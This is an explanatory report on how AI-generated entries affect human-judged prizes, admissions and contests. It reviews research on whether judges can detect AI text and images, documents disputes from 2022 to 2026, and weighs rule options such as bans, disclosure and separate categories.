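# Keeping human-judged prizes and selection contests fair when AI entries are hard to detect

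## What human-judged contests measure and what AI entries change

In a human-judged contest, people read, look at or try out submitted work and decide who receives something scarce. Examples include literary and photography prizes, research grants, university admissions and hackathons, which are short, timed events where teams build software. Since OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, organisers of all these contests have had to deal with entrants who have cheap access to generative AI, software that produces text, images, video or program code on request.

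Some entries are now AI-generated, meaning an AI system produced most of the result, even if a person prompted it, chose among versions or edited lightly. Others are AI-assisted, meaning a person did most of the work and used AI for part of it, such as research, editing or retouching. Judges usually see only the finished piece and often know nothing about its provenance, the history of who or what made it, with which tools and in what steps.

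### How a contest runs

An organiser publishes a call with the rules and a deadline, and entrants send in their work. First readers narrow the entries to a longlist or shortlist. A panel of judges then chooses the winners, and the organiser announces the award and often publishes the work.

The Commonwealth Short Story Prize is an annual award for unpublished fiction. Its readers assess entries anonymously over several rounds and pass a longlist of 200 to a chair and five judges, according to the Commonwealth Foundation's *Commonwealth Short Story Prize* page. The panel picks about twenty-five stories for a shortlist, then five regional winners, then one overall winner. The Foundation's *Revisit the 2026 prize* (2026) reports 7,806 entries that year. Readers therefore rejected about 97% of the stories before the panel saw any, at the stage when the organiser had the most entries and knew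 the least about each.

Publication is the last stage of a contest and brings by far the largest audience. Internet users noticed garbled characters on two workers' vests in a photograph only after it had won first prize in a photography contest in the Chinese city of Hohhot (Global Times, *First-prize winner in city photography contest disqualified*, 2026).

### What organisers want to learn

A prize jury mainly judges the quality of the piece in front of it, but most prizes also have other aims. The Commonwealth Foundation, for example, describes its purpose as supporting emerging talent and less-heard voices, which concerns writers as much as stories.

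A grant panel has to judge a plan for work that has not been done yet. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) asks its reviewers how important the proposed research is, how rigorous and feasible the methods are, and whether the team has the expertise and resources to carry it out.

Admissions officers value the essay only as evidence about the applicant. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) explain in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* that essays have traditionally let applicants show writing ability, motivation and fit with the programme, beyond what grades and test scores reveal. The public policy master's programme they studied asked for five essays of 250 to 500 words, along with transcripts and three letters of recommendation.

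Hackathon judges assess both the product and what the team managed in the time available. At a student hackathon at Grand Valley State University, judges award points for innovation, user experience, quality and impact, and consider whether the app was "ambitious or creative given the timeframe". *Judging Plan*, a guide from the student hackathon league Major League Hacking (MLH), recommends judging in person in the style of a science fair. Some hackathons require entrants to use AI. XPRIZE (2026) ran one with a $2 million purse for building solutions to real-world problems.

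The harm from an AI-generated entry depends on what the organiser wants from the contest. A town that wants a good poster still gets one, although entrants who followed a no-AI rule can fairly complain. A university that wants to know how well an applicant writes learns very little from an AI-generated essay.

### Why effort made work informative

The economist Michael Spence gave the standard account of this in 1973, writing about education. Employers cannot see ability directly. If a degree is harder for less able people to get, able people will get one more often, and an employer can infer something about ability from it even if the graduate learned nothing useful. *Signaling Design* (2025) describes costly signalling as actions "that are more burdensome for those of lower ability". A degree that was equally burdensome for everyone would not signal ability in this way.

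A small example shows what happens when that difference disappears. Suppose 100 people enter a contest, 20 of them able and 80 less so. Each would work up to ten hours for the chance of winning that a polished entry brings. Polishing takes 48 hours divided by the entrant's ability score, which is 8 for the able and 2 for everyone else. This formula follows a textbook chapter, *Signalling*, in which a worker's cost of education is a fixed amount divided by ability. Then an AI tool becomes available that can polish anyone's entry in half an hour.

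| | Hours for an able entrant | Hours for a less able entrant | Who submits polished work | Chance that a polished entry has an able maker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 6 | 24 | The 20 able entrants | 100% |
| With AI | 0.5 | 0.5 | All 100 | 20% |

When entrants use an AI tool, judges who pick a polished entry are no more likely to find an able person than if they had chosen at random.

In real contests, polish is an imperfect sign of ability. Suppose 20 of 100 entrants are able, and that before AI, 90% of them and 10% of the others managed a polished entry. Judges would have seen 18 polished entries from the first group and 8 from the second, so about 69% of the polished work came from able people. If AI raises those shares to 95% and 85%, the counts become 19 and 68, and the figure drops to about 22%. The average entry has improved, so judges may well think the entrants are more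 able than before.

The closest measurements come from job applications. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied coding jobs on the platform Freelancer.com, where workers send a short written proposal and a price. Before large language models (the technology behind ChatGPT) came into wide use, a proposal one standard deviation more tailored to the job raised a worker's chance of being hired as much as bidding $26 less. Afterwards, employers gave tailoring far less weight, and it no longer predicted whether the hired worker would complete the job. Galdin and Silbert also simulated an extreme case in which proposals carry no information. In that simulation, employers hired workers from the top fifth of ability 19% less often and workers from the bottom fifth 14% more often.

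Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026), in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, found a smaller loss and explain why its size can vary. In their model the quality of a pitch is

s = a + e + G·b + ε

where a is effort, e is expertise, b is the boost a particular person gets from AI, G is 1 if AI is available and 0 if not, and ε is noise. The evaluator wants to know e and sees only s. The evaluator's average squared error is then (1 − ρ²) times the variance of expertise, where ρ is the correlation between pitch and expertise. For a rough sense of scale, Galdin and Silbert estimate a correlation of 0.55 between proposals and ability before AI. Put into the formula, that leaves about 70% of the original uncertainty. Written applications were a modest guide even in the old days.

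AI's effect on ρ depends on who gains more from it. If weaker candidates gain somewhat more, pitches become more similar and errors rise. Evaluators do better than before if experts gain much more, because the pitches then differ more. Cowgill and colleagues had job candidates and entrepreneurs write pitches with and without ChatGPT, then compared evaluators' guesses with the writers' known experience. Access to ChatGPT increased screening errors by 4–9% on average, but it made screening more accurate among writers from non-English-speaking countries, because the experts in that group gained more.

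*Labor market signals* (2026), a study of cover letters, found that AI improved weaker applicants' letters most but won them no extra interviews, because the improvement was in standardised passages to which recruiters gave little weight. The example with 100 entrants is therefore a worst case. A contest comes closer to it the more its judges reward polish that anyone can now get from AI.

### What anonymous judging removes

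Many contests hide entrants' names from judges so that fame, friendship or prejudice cannot sway the result. Anonymity seems to help newcomers. The Commonwealth Foundation's *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize* (2026) credits free entry and anonymous judging for the many finalists who are early in their careers, and all but three of the 25 writers on the 2026 shortlist were new to that stage of the prize. Grant-makers also worry about reputation, even where they do not hide names. NIH reviewers no longer score applicants' expertise numerically, a change that *Washington Update*, published by FASEB, a federation of American biology societies, links to reducing reputational bias.

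Anonymity also removes most of a judge's clues to who or what produced an entry. A judge who knows an entrant's name can compare the entry with earlier work and find teachers or editors who may have seen drafts. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, found that after Freelancer.com introduced an AI writing tool, the correlation between tailored cover letters and callbacks fell by 52%, and employers shifted towards workers' job histories. Judges of anonymous entries have no such history to consult. Dropping anonymity would be a poor remedy, because it would probably hurt newcomers most, who have little history to show.

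Entries only have to be anonymous to the judges, however. The organiser's office knows who entered and can collect process evidence (drafts, notes, file histories, raw camera files) without showing it to the panel.

### Three meanings of "undetectable"

People who call AI entries undetectable may mean different tests. One is whether a judge can tell by reading or looking at the finished work, with limited time and many other entries to judge. Judges can miss things that others catch later. Scientists spotted signs of AI in a microscope video that had already won a Nikon competition, according to TechSpot's *Nikon photography contest winner loses title* (2026).

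AI-detection software estimates from the finished work alone whether AI produced it, using patterns too subtle or scattered for most readers to notice. It can process thousands of entries, but it gives only an estimate and does not show how the piece was made.

An investigator examines drafts, file metadata, correspondence and the entrant's answers in an interview. This evidence can settle questions that the finished work leaves open, if the entrant kept records. Gathering and reviewing it is slow, however. The Caine Prize's review of a single story ran from 11 October to 11 November 2026, according to its *Press* page, so an organiser can investigate finalists but hardly a whole field.

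The tests can disagree about the same entry. Mutsaka (2026) reports in *Caine Prize clears Zimbabwean author of AI writing allegations* that a detector had rated almost the whole winning story as AI-generated, but the prize's investigation cleared its author.

### Measuring mistakes

Four terms describe how well a judge or a detector performs. Take 1,000 entries, of which 200 are AI-generated.

- The **base rate** is the share of all entries that really are AI-generated, before anyone runs a test. Here it is 20%. Organisers seldom know it.
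- The **false positive rate** is the share of human-made works that a detector wrongly flags as AI. If it flags 8 of the 800, the rate is 1%.
- The **false negative rate** is the share of AI-generated works that it fails to flag. If it misses 60 of the 200, the rate is 30%.
- **AUC**, short for "area under the curve", is the chance that a judge or detector rates a random AI work as more AI-like than a random human one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Isley and colleagues measured 0.70 for admissions officers reading application essays.

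Companies tend to set their detectors to flag very few human works. Isley and colleagues point out that detectors with such a low false positive rate may miss a good deal of AI writing.

### The main cases, 2022–2026

Organisers have responded to AI entries in very different ways. The Indie Game Awards disqualified a game (Slashdot, *Do Gamers Hate AI?*), while a fair brought in new rules (Bensimon, 2026, *An AI-altered photo of a ram won a Maryland State Fair contest*). Two game-making contests are closing for good (Slashdot, 2026, *Australian STEM Videogame Challenge Canceled Due To AI*; Chalk, 2026, *AI kills another coding competition*). A Beijing News report, *AI作品接连获奖风波背后* (徐, 2026), covers several disputes in China. All of these cases became public, so we can't tell from them how many AI-generated entries have won unnoticed.

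| Contest | Year | Medium | Outcome | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado State Fair | 2022 | Digital art | AI-generated image won; award stood | Widely reported |
| Sony World Photography Awards | 2023 | Image | Winner revealed AI use and declined the award | Widely reported |
| Akutagawa Prize, Japan | 2024 | Novel | Winner disclosed some ChatGPT text; award stood | Widely reported |
| US public policy master's admissions | 2025 | Essays | Detector flagged at least one essay from 56% of applicants; process overhauled | Isley and colleagues |
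| Indie Game Awards | 2025 | Video game | *Clair Obscur* disqualified | Slashdot |
| Hohhot bimonthly photo contest | 2025 | Photograph | First prize revoked in July 2026 | Global Times |
| Huazhu hotel group photo contest | 2026 | Photograph | First place cancelled; AI use never confirmed | 徐 |
| Dongguan emergency bureau contest | 2026 | Calligraphy | Second prize withdrawn | 徐 |
| Commonwealth Short Story Prize | 2026 | Short stories | Awards upheld; next edition postponed | Commonwealth Foundation |
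| Maryland State Fair | 2026 | Photograph | AI-altered image won; new rules followed | Bensimon |
| Nikon Small World in Motion | 2026 | Microscope video | Winner lost title | TechSpot |
| Caine Prize for African Writing | 2026 | Short story | Author cleared; award upheld | Caine Prize |
| Australian STEM Videogame Challenge | 2026 | Student video games | 2026 edition is the last | Slashdot |
| Atari Homebrew Awards | 2026 | Hobbyist video games | Ended after eight years | Chalk |

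## Whether judges can recognise AI work

Judges recognise some AI work, but their accuracy ranged from chance to nearly perfect in experiments published in 2025 and 2026. The most useful evidence for an organiser comes from a real selection process, because it covers both what the judges noticed and how they treated the entrants they suspected.

### A master's programme that banned AI

Isley and colleagues analysed 7,462 applications that the public policy master's programme received between 2020 and 2025. Applicants had always signed a statement that they had received no prohibited help with writing or translation. From 2023 the statement also ruled out generative AI. To see how many complied, the researchers ran the essays through GPTZero, a commercial detector, and counted only those it labelled "AI written" with high confidence.

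In the three cycles before ChatGPT, GPTZero flagged at least one essay from roughly 1% of applicants, presumably in error. That share rose to 22% in 2023, 45% in 2024 and 56% in 2025. A second detector, Pangram, gave 46% for 2025. Most of these applicants did not use AI to write all their essays, since GPTZero flagged only 29% of individual essays that year. However, the 56% excludes applicants who used AI only for parts of essays, which the programme also banned. Including essays that GPTZero labelled as a mixture of human and AI writing raises the share to 72%.

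International applicants were more likely than domestic applicants to submit an AI-generated essay (69% against 39%), and younger applicants were more likely to do so than older ones. Test scores and undergraduate subject made little difference overall, so the practice was not concentrated among weak candidates.

The quality of the essays rose sharply after ChatGPT's release, particularly among international applicants. To measure quality, the researchers had a language model grade each essay on seven dimensions, from grammar to evidence of leadership, and weighted the grades to match admissions officers' ratings of a sample. Most of the gain was in grammar, style and clarity. Substance improved less, and some of that improvement had started before ChatGPT, so AI may not have caused it.

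In the 2023 and 2024 admissions cycles, each AI-flagged essay was associated with a 7.7 percentage point lower chance of admission. Some of that gap could reflect other differences between applicants, so the researchers adjusted for about 400 variables, including grades, test scores, work experience and the strength of recommendation letters. They trained one model to predict from these variables how many AI-flagged essays a person would submit, and another to predict whether the person would get in. People who submitted more AI-flagged essays than predicted got in less often than predicted, by 1.5 percentage points per extra essay. The average AI user submitted 2.32 such essays, which makes about 3.5 points in total.

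That estimate still includes whatever applicants gained from having a better essay. When the researchers also adjusted for essay quality, the penalty grew to 2.6 points per essay, or about 6 points for the typical AI user. The larger figure is closer to a penalty for AI use itself, but it is less reliable because someone who wrote an equally good essay unaided may be a stronger applicant in ways the data don't show.

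The admissions office had no official penalty for AI use. It did not screen essays with a detector or systematically investigate breaches of the ban. If applicants lost places because of AI use itself, it was because individual readers marked them down.

### What the admissions officers noticed

To test whether readers could have done this, Isley and colleagues gave five admissions officers 100 real essays on the same topic. GPTZero had flagged half of them, and the two halves came from applicants with similar backgrounds. The officers rated each essay's quality and placed it on a six-step scale from "very likely human" to "very likely AI". One officer stopped after 60 essays, which left 460 ratings.

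These ratings produced the AUC of 0.70 mentioned earlier. Of the essays that the officers placed on the AI side of the scale, GPTZero classified 68% as AI-generated, and of those on the human side, it classified 70% as human. These shares imply that the officers placed about 71% of the AI essays on the AI side, along with about a third of the human ones.

The officers also differed from one another. One rated almost every essay "moderately likely human", whether a person or an AI had written it. An applicant's risk of being suspected would therefore depend partly on which officer read the essay.

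Officers gave lower marks to essays they suspected were written by AI. For each step towards "very likely AI", they rated an essay's quality about 0.12 points lower on a six-point scale, after adjustment for the essay's measured quality and for differences between officers. An essay at the AI end of the scale would lose about 0.6 points compared with one at the human end. After the researchers accounted for the officers' suspicions, GPTZero's label made no measurable difference to the ratings. This small test suggests that a human-written essay lost about as much as an AI essay when officers were equally suspicious of it.

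Causation could partly run the other way. An officer may give an essay a low mark because it is dull, and then suspect AI for the same reason.

A more basic limitation is that nobody knows for certain who or what wrote the study's essays, because a detector supplied the labels. If the detector missed an AI essay, an officer who correctly suspected it would have scored an error. But officers and the detector may also respond to the same habits of style, even in human writing, which would make the officers look more accurate than they are. The test also asked officers to look for AI in a pile where half the essays contained it, so it may overstate how well readers would spot AI while working through ordinary applications with other things on their minds. The admission penalty comes from one programme, and an unmeasured difference between applicants could explain some of it.

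Results from other studies of application essays vary widely. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviews 30 recent experiments on recognising AI text, images and voices. In one, 17 readers from medical school admissions committees identified the authorship of personal statements correctly 56% of the time. In another, two people who rated applicants to a physical therapy programme scored 97% and 99%. Ramos concludes that people in general do no better than chance, which seems a little too pessimistic. Many of the experiments had only a handful of raters, and the review based its margins of error on the number of raters, regardless of how many items each one judged, which makes it hard for a small study to rule out guessing.

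### Fiction read blind

A judge of a fiction prize might fail to recognise an AI story and also think it the best entry. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, tested how often readers prefer AI writing when they don't know who wrote it. They recruited 28 writers, nearly all from leading US programmes for the Master of Fine Arts (MFA), the usual advanced degree in creative writing. They asked the writers and three AI models to write a passage of up to 450 words in the style of one of 50 celebrated authors, following the same detailed description of its content.

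The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers then acted as judges, though no writer judged their own work. They saw a human passage and an AI passage side by side and chose which was better and, separately, which was closer to the author's style. They made 10,920 judgments in total.

In the first round, the AI models worked from instructions and sample passages. In the second, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. The table shows the odds of readers choosing the AI passage over the human one. Figures above 1 mean that readers favoured the AI passage.

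| Readers | Quality, prompted AI | Quality, fine-tuned AI | Style, prompted AI | Style, fine-tuned AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MFA-trained | 0.13 | 1.87 | 0.16 | 8.16 |
| General | 1.82 | 5.42 | 1.06 | 16.65 |

Trained readers preferred human writing to prompted AI writing by roughly eight to one on quality, but leaned towards the AI writing when the model had been fine-tuned. Chakrabarty and colleagues estimate that a trained reader would pick the fine-tuned model's passage as better written 58% of the time, and a general reader 70%.

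Clichés seem to be part of the explanation. Before fine-tuning, trained readers disliked the passages that a detector scored as most AI-like, and cliché density accounted for about 16% of that effect. After fine-tuning, it accounted for no measurable share. The detector, Pangram, flagged 97% of the prompted passages but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. For a typical author, fine-tuning and generating 100,000 words of raw output cost $81, though an entrant would still need some technical skill and digital copies of the author's books.

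The experiment favoured AI more than a short story prize would, because the researchers supplied the content and nobody had to sustain a plot for several thousand words. The human writers were also imitating someone else, which may not be what they do best. However, the models date from 2024, and current ones are far more capable.

Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, report the same contest with 131 general readers and add interviews with the writers. The researchers decided each pair by majority vote. Expert judges preferred the human passage in 82.7% of pairs when the AI was only prompted, and the AI passage in 62% after it was fine-tuned. The experts were the same 28 people as before, so these figures do not independently confirm the earlier result.

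In interviews, 21 of the writers reacted to learning that they had chosen AI passages over human ones. Several had believed they could tell the difference. One, who regularly edits high school essays and thought they were good at spotting AI, called the passages "surprising and frightening". Another expected to start running all their students' work through AI checkers. A third said AI had made them more suspicious as a reader. Judges who lose confidence in this way could become too suspicious of human work, although the interviews did not test that.

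### Why expert and general readers disagree

The judges in these experiments had to explain their choices, and general readers and experts gave different kinds of reasons. General readers tended to praise writing that flowed well and was easy to follow. One complained about unbearably long sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, a novelist known for them. Experts wrote more, quoted more and paid closer attention to the narrator's voice, the imagery and what the characters wanted. They often penalised passages that explained too much.

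AI models prompted in the ordinary way are good at being clear and fluent, so they do well with readers who mainly want those things. Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, found a similar split across five earlier datasets with 1,471 stories and 101 readers. They started from the idea that a reader's opinion of a story is a weighted sum of its features:

U = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

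Each x measures one feature of the text, such as sentence length or how much the emotional tone varies, and each w is the importance the reader gives that feature. The researchers used a more flexible model to estimate the weights because a simple weighted sum did not fit readers' tastes well. They then had software sort readers by their weights alone, with no information about who was an expert, and it found two groups. The first, mostly general readers, gave more weight to readability and rich sentence structure. The second, mostly critics and professional writers, gave more weight to the development of themes, the rhythm of sentences and changes in feeling.

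Readers with more literary expertise preferred the AI text less often. Business students preferred it in 58% of comparisons, literature students in 23%, and two groups of literary experts in 13% and 2%. But these figures exaggerate the effect of expertise, because the experts also saw better human writing. The business students compared AI text with work by average writers, while the expert group at 2% compared it with stories from *The New Yorker*.

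Experts also agree with each other more than general readers do. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, the experts in Chakrabarty and Dhillon's experiment scored between 0.41 and 0.67, and the general readers between 0.07 and 0.22. A contest that uses untrained volunteers as first readers may therefore send prompted AI stories to a panel that dislikes them, and reject human stories that the panel would have liked. Expert first readers would reduce this problem, but they offer much less protection against an entrant who has fine-tuned a model.

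### Readers who use AI every day

Judging literature and spotting AI writing are different skills, and the second seems to come from using AI a lot. Most people have little skill at spotting AI writing. In *Can Humans Tell?*, a 2026 study of news writing, 1,054 participants could not distinguish human text from the output of any of six language models.

Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, hired readers to label non-fiction articles of under 1,000 words, half of them written by humans and half generated by AI. Four readers who never used AI for writing correctly identified 57% of the AI articles and mislabelled about half of the human ones, which is little better than guessing, yet their average confidence was 4 out of 5. Five readers who often used AI for writing identified 93% of the AI articles and mislabelled about 4% of the human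 ones.

Those five went on to read 300 articles in all, some of which the researchers had paraphrased or "humanized" to hide their origin. The five had no training or feedback, but their majority vote was wrong about only one article. They looked for words that AI overuses, formulaic structure and vaguely optimistic endings, while the inexperienced readers tended to treat any fancy word or neutral tone as a sign of AI.

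The five readers were much less reliable individually than when their votes were combined. One had done well until the researchers switched to a newer model, o1-pro, but then caught only 17% of the AI articles, and none once they had been humanized. Two others wrongly accused 23% and 30% of the human authors in one of the batches of using AI. An organiser who relies on a single colleague thought to be good at spotting AI could easily pick someone who makes similar errors.

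The sample of five people was very small, and the articles were journalism by 2024-era models. Still, the approach could work for a shortlist. Having five experienced readers judge 25 finalists would take 125 readings, while the 7,806 entries to the 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize would have taken 39,030. The approach would probably work poorly against fiction from fine-tuned models, which lacks many of the traits these readers look for.

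### AI images and photographs

People often recognise AI images more reliably than AI text, but the results depend heavily on which images the researchers choose. The most encouraging result comes from *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (Kim and Kim, 2026), in which 1,664 adults each judged 20 portraits and were right 85% of the time on average. Some of the portraits were real photographs, and the rest came from ChatGPT-4o or Google's Imagen 3. The study ran from August 2025 to January 2026. Accuracy fell with age, more steeply on phones than on computers. More confident participants also tended to be more accurate, unlike the inexperienced readers in the article experiment.

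A reanalysis of the same data, *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), puts accuracy at 80% for the ChatGPT images and 89% for the Imagen images. It also reports that the best AI models now beat young adults at this task but are worse at estimating when they might be wrong.

At the other end, Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, found that 165 people were right 54% of the time. He deliberately picked difficult images made with Midjourney, an image generator, and participants spent an average of 7.3 seconds on each. The results of *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (2025) fall in between. Participants recognised about 80% of real photographs, but only 58% of AI images of everyday scenes and 40% of AI images of more unusual ones.

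| Experiment | Images | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and Kim | Portraits | 85% |
| *Bridging the Gap* | Everyday scenes | 69% |
| *Bridging the Gap* | Unusual scenes | 60% |
| Pavão | Difficult cases | 54% |

A photography contest probably resembles the harder tests, because an entrant can generate hundreds of pictures and submit the best one. *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025) similarly selected 450 realistic images from more than 3,000. Detection also depends on the generator. In one experiment that Ramos covers, 104 adults caught 64% of AI-generated landscapes, buildings and interiors overall, but only 29% of those from FLUX.1-dev. Contest judges have some advantages over test participants, such as larger files and more than seven seconds to look at each one.

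Training helps somewhat. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*, Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026) tested 32 US government analysts before and after a 30-minute lesson on flaws such as malformed hands, garbled lettering and inconsistent shadows. The analysts' accuracy rose from 72% to about 81%, mainly because they mistook fewer real photographs for AI. This result is unusually good, since earlier courses often made people better at catching fakes but also more suspicious of real pictures. But the images came from older generators, and newer ones produce fewer of the flaws the lesson covered.

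### What to tell judges

A judge who is often right about AI can still do a lot of harm by acting on suspicion. If judges performed like the admissions officers on the 1,000 entries in the earlier example, they would suspect about 140 of the 200 AI-generated entries and about 265 of the 800 human ones. Roughly two-thirds of the entrants under suspicion would have done nothing wrong, and if each judge quietly took off a few marks, those entrants would never find out.

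Some of that suspicion would be little more than dislike. Dibia (2026), in *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, examined 863 critical Amazon reviews of 78 bestselling books. Reviewers raised AI authorship in 35% of the critical reviews of books about generative AI, and in no more than 6% of those in any other category. Many used "AI-generated" as a general complaint about shallow or formulaic writing. For a few books, though, several reviewers independently pointed to concrete signs, such as leftover chatbot responses or an author who did not seem to exist. Specific reports like these are much more useful to an organiser than general complaints.

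The evidence is less clear on how severely people mark down work they believe is AI-made. Dibia cites an experiment in which 565 participants rated identical paintings lower when they were labelled as AI-made. But *Know Your Author* (2026) found no reliable difference in ratings between short stories labelled as human, labelled as AI or left unlabelled. Stories labelled as AI did get slightly lower ratings than those labelled as human, and an experiment with only about 250 readers could have missed a modest penalty. Judges are likely to vary too, especially if some think using AI is cheating and others don't mind it.

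Organisers should tell judges explicitly whether suspicion of AI use may affect a score, and the safest instruction is that it may not. Judges can still mark down clichés, thin characters or a muddled argument, because those are faults whoever wrote the entry. They should apply the same standard to every entry and deduct nothing for a guess about its origin.

Judges also need a way to report entries they suspect are AI work, or their suspicions will probably affect the scores anyway. A short form is enough, asking for the entry number, the passages or details that raised the concern and how sure the judge is. Judges should fill it in after scoring and send it to the organiser's office without discussing it with the rest of the panel, so that a second report about the same entry counts as independent evidence. The office can then decide whether to investigate, and the entry keeps its place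 and score in the meantime.

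## Deciding which uses of AI a contest allows

When a judge reports a suspicious entry, the organiser can do little unless the contest has a rule defining what entrants may not do. In several of the best-known disputes, there was no such rule, or it was so vague that both sides could cite it.

Organisers have four main options.

| Rule | Suits a contest that | Main cost to the organiser | Usual failure |
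|---|---|---|---|
| Ban AI | Rewards a person's own skill | Investigating complaints | Some entrants ignore it, and others can't tell which everyday tools it covers |
| Allow listed uses | Rewards skill but accepts ordinary software | Writing the list and updating it each year | New tools fall between the items |
| Allow anything disclosed | Mainly wants good work | Collecting disclosures and deciding what to do about them | Entrants stay silent or describe their AI use vaguely |
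| Create a separate category | Wants to reward both kinds of work | Extra judging and prizes, with checks on both categories | People enter the wrong category |

### Rules that left AI out

The Colorado State Fair runs an annual art exhibition with categories such as painting, photography and digital art. In 2022 Jason Allen, the owner of a small games company, won the $300 first prize for emerging digital artists with *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, which he had made with Midjourney. According to Hyperallergic's *AI Beats Out Human Artists at Art Competition*, he spent more than 80 hours refining prompts and produced 900 images. He then enlarged the one he chose with a second AI tool and printed it on canvas.

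Allen openly credited the work to himself "via Midjourney" but didn't explain the phrase, and the judges have said they didn't know what it meant, according to *Midjourney AI-Generated Art Wins Colorado State Fair Prize*. Smithsonian magazine's *Art Made With Artificial Intelligence Wins at State Fair* reports that Allen says he also told fair officials about the tool. Both accounts may be true, since the officials may not have told the judges. Dagny McKinley, one of the two judges, told Hyperallergic that the story in the picture was among the first things that drew her to it.

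Allen seems to have been right when he told Roose (2022), in *AI-Generated Art Won a Prize. Artists Aren't Happy*, "I won, and I didn't break any rules." The rules in force, set out in the Colorado State Fair's *Fine Arts Exhibition* (2022), defined digital art as any artistic practice that "uses digital technology as part of the creative or presentation process". They also required "original artwork" but did not define it. Scott Stoller, the fair's general manager, later told the TV station KOAA that nobody who looked through the requirements had reported a violation.

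The next year, the fair made three changes (Colorado State Fair, *Fine Arts Exhibition*, 2023). It required artists to disclose whether they had used an "Artificial Intelligence Generator", expressly included AI art in its definition of digital art, and added a definition that limited original art to pieces created directly by an artist's hand or by a tool the hand controls. The last change fits badly with the other two because it is unclear whether someone typing a prompt controls the tool by hand.

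Maryland's state fair had a similar problem four years later, when far more people knew what AI could do. Its 2026 photography contest included a class called "Neon Lights", with an $11 first prize and a note that pictures "may be embellished". The general rules, in Maryland State Fair's *Section H* (2026), told photographers to use the sharpen button only once, but to "go hog wild" in classes that allowed Photoshop embellishment. The rules did not mention AI. The winner was "The R.A.M.", an AI-altered picture of a ram by Guy Alston.

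In *An open letter to the Board of Directors*, the Baltimore photographer Wriston (2026) asked the fair to take back the prize, ban AI-generated images and make entrants attest that they had used a camera. He argued that the picture broke the existing rules because it was not a photograph and appeared to come from a text prompt. Bensimon describes it as an altered photo. The difference matters because an entrant who added AI effects to a photograph of a ram arguably embellished it, which an entrant who only typed a prompt could not have done. But the fair had neither defined a photograph nor said where embellishment ended, so Wriston's case rested on the ordinary meaning of "photograph". The fair responded to the outcry with new rules on generative AI.

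The organisers in Hohhot had a stronger reason to revoke their first prize. According to Global Times, they found that the winning image was not an original photograph the entrant had taken of a real scene. A contest that requires such a photograph can exclude a fully generated picture without mentioning AI, but it still needs a rule for editing.

### Banning AI

A ban on AI can be stated briefly, and it suits contests meant to find out what a person can do. It works best where organisers can settle doubts about whether an entry complies. In 2026, the Larimer County Farmers' Market in Colorado held a poster contest whose only rule was no AI. Several people complained that some entries looked AI-generated. According to *AI or artist?* (VandenEinde, 2026), organisers talked to the artists about how they worked and asked for proof. One artist, who wanted to stay anonymous, showed them the carved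 linoleum block used to print the poster.

The market got proof only by asking artists for it after members of the public had raised doubts. A printmaker can show the block, but someone who paints on a tablet may have only the finished file unless the organiser told entrants beforehand to keep their working versions.

A ban without checks mainly restrains people who would obey it anyway. Applicants to the master's programme that Isley and colleagues studied had agreed to a ban, but a large group apparently broke it, and those who complied had to compete against them.

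Even honest entrants may not know what a ban covers. Fstoppers' *Is Banning AI in Photo Contests Consistent?* (2026) points out that many photography contests ban AI without distinguishing noise reduction from generative fill. Noise reduction removes the speckle from a picture taken in poor light, and much current software uses AI to do it. Generative fill adds new content to a chosen area. Under a bare "no AI" rule, a photographer who uses AI to remove speckle from a night sky breaks the rule as much as one who uses it to add a moon. Cautious entrants will give up tools that their rivals keep using.

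A better ban names the technology and the forbidden actions. Florida State Fair's *Spirit Of The Fair Photography Contest Handbook* (2026), which covers the 2027 contest, prohibits generative AI used "to create, replace, or enhance any part of the image". The ban on enhancing is hard to follow because photographers often can't tell which sharpening and enlarging tools use generative models to invent fine detail.

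The handbook also forbids adding, duplicating, deleting or moving objects, whatever software the entrant uses. This makes enforcement easier because, if a moon appears in the entry but not in the original shot, the organiser doesn't have to work out whether the entrant added it with AI or by hand.

### Why percentage limits fail

AI use has no agreed unit, so organisers who find a ban too strict will have trouble defining a percentage limit instead. Suppose a contest allows 10% AI in a 3,000-word story. One entrant writes the story and has a chatbot polish it, which changes 450 words in nearly every sentence. The AI share is 15% if organisers count the words changed, but close to 100% if they count the sentences changed. Another entrant gets the plot, the characters and the ending from a chatbot and then writes every sentence herself. The AI share of her story is zero by either measure, although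 AI probably contributed more to it than to the first story.

Pictures have the same problem. In a photograph of an empty savannah, a generated lion might cover 2% of the pixels but change the subject. AI noise reduction alters nearly every pixel but leaves the scene unchanged.

The Colorado State Fair's rules show how hard it is to maintain percentage limits, even for ordinary editing. In 2022 and 2023, the fair allowed colour correction of "10% or less" in the photography category and moved photographs with more than that to the category for digitally manipulated photographs. It did not say what the 10% was a percentage of. The fair's *2026 Fine Arts Exhibition Competition and Entry Requirements* (2026) raises the limit for colour correction to 20%, but still defines a digitally manipulated photograph as one edited "by more than 10%". A photograph with 15% colour correction therefore seems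 to belong in both categories.

Even authors may not know what percentage of their text came from AI. Rie Kudan won the Akutagawa Prize, a leading Japanese award for emerging writers, in January 2024 for *Tokyo-to Dojo-to*, a novel set in a near-future Tokyo where people rely on AI. The selection committee called it "practically flawless", according to Smithsonian magazine's *ChatGPT Helped Write This Award-Winning Japanese Novel*. In her acceptance speech, which The Japan Times quoted, Kudan said that "probably about 5% of the whole text" came directly from generative AI.

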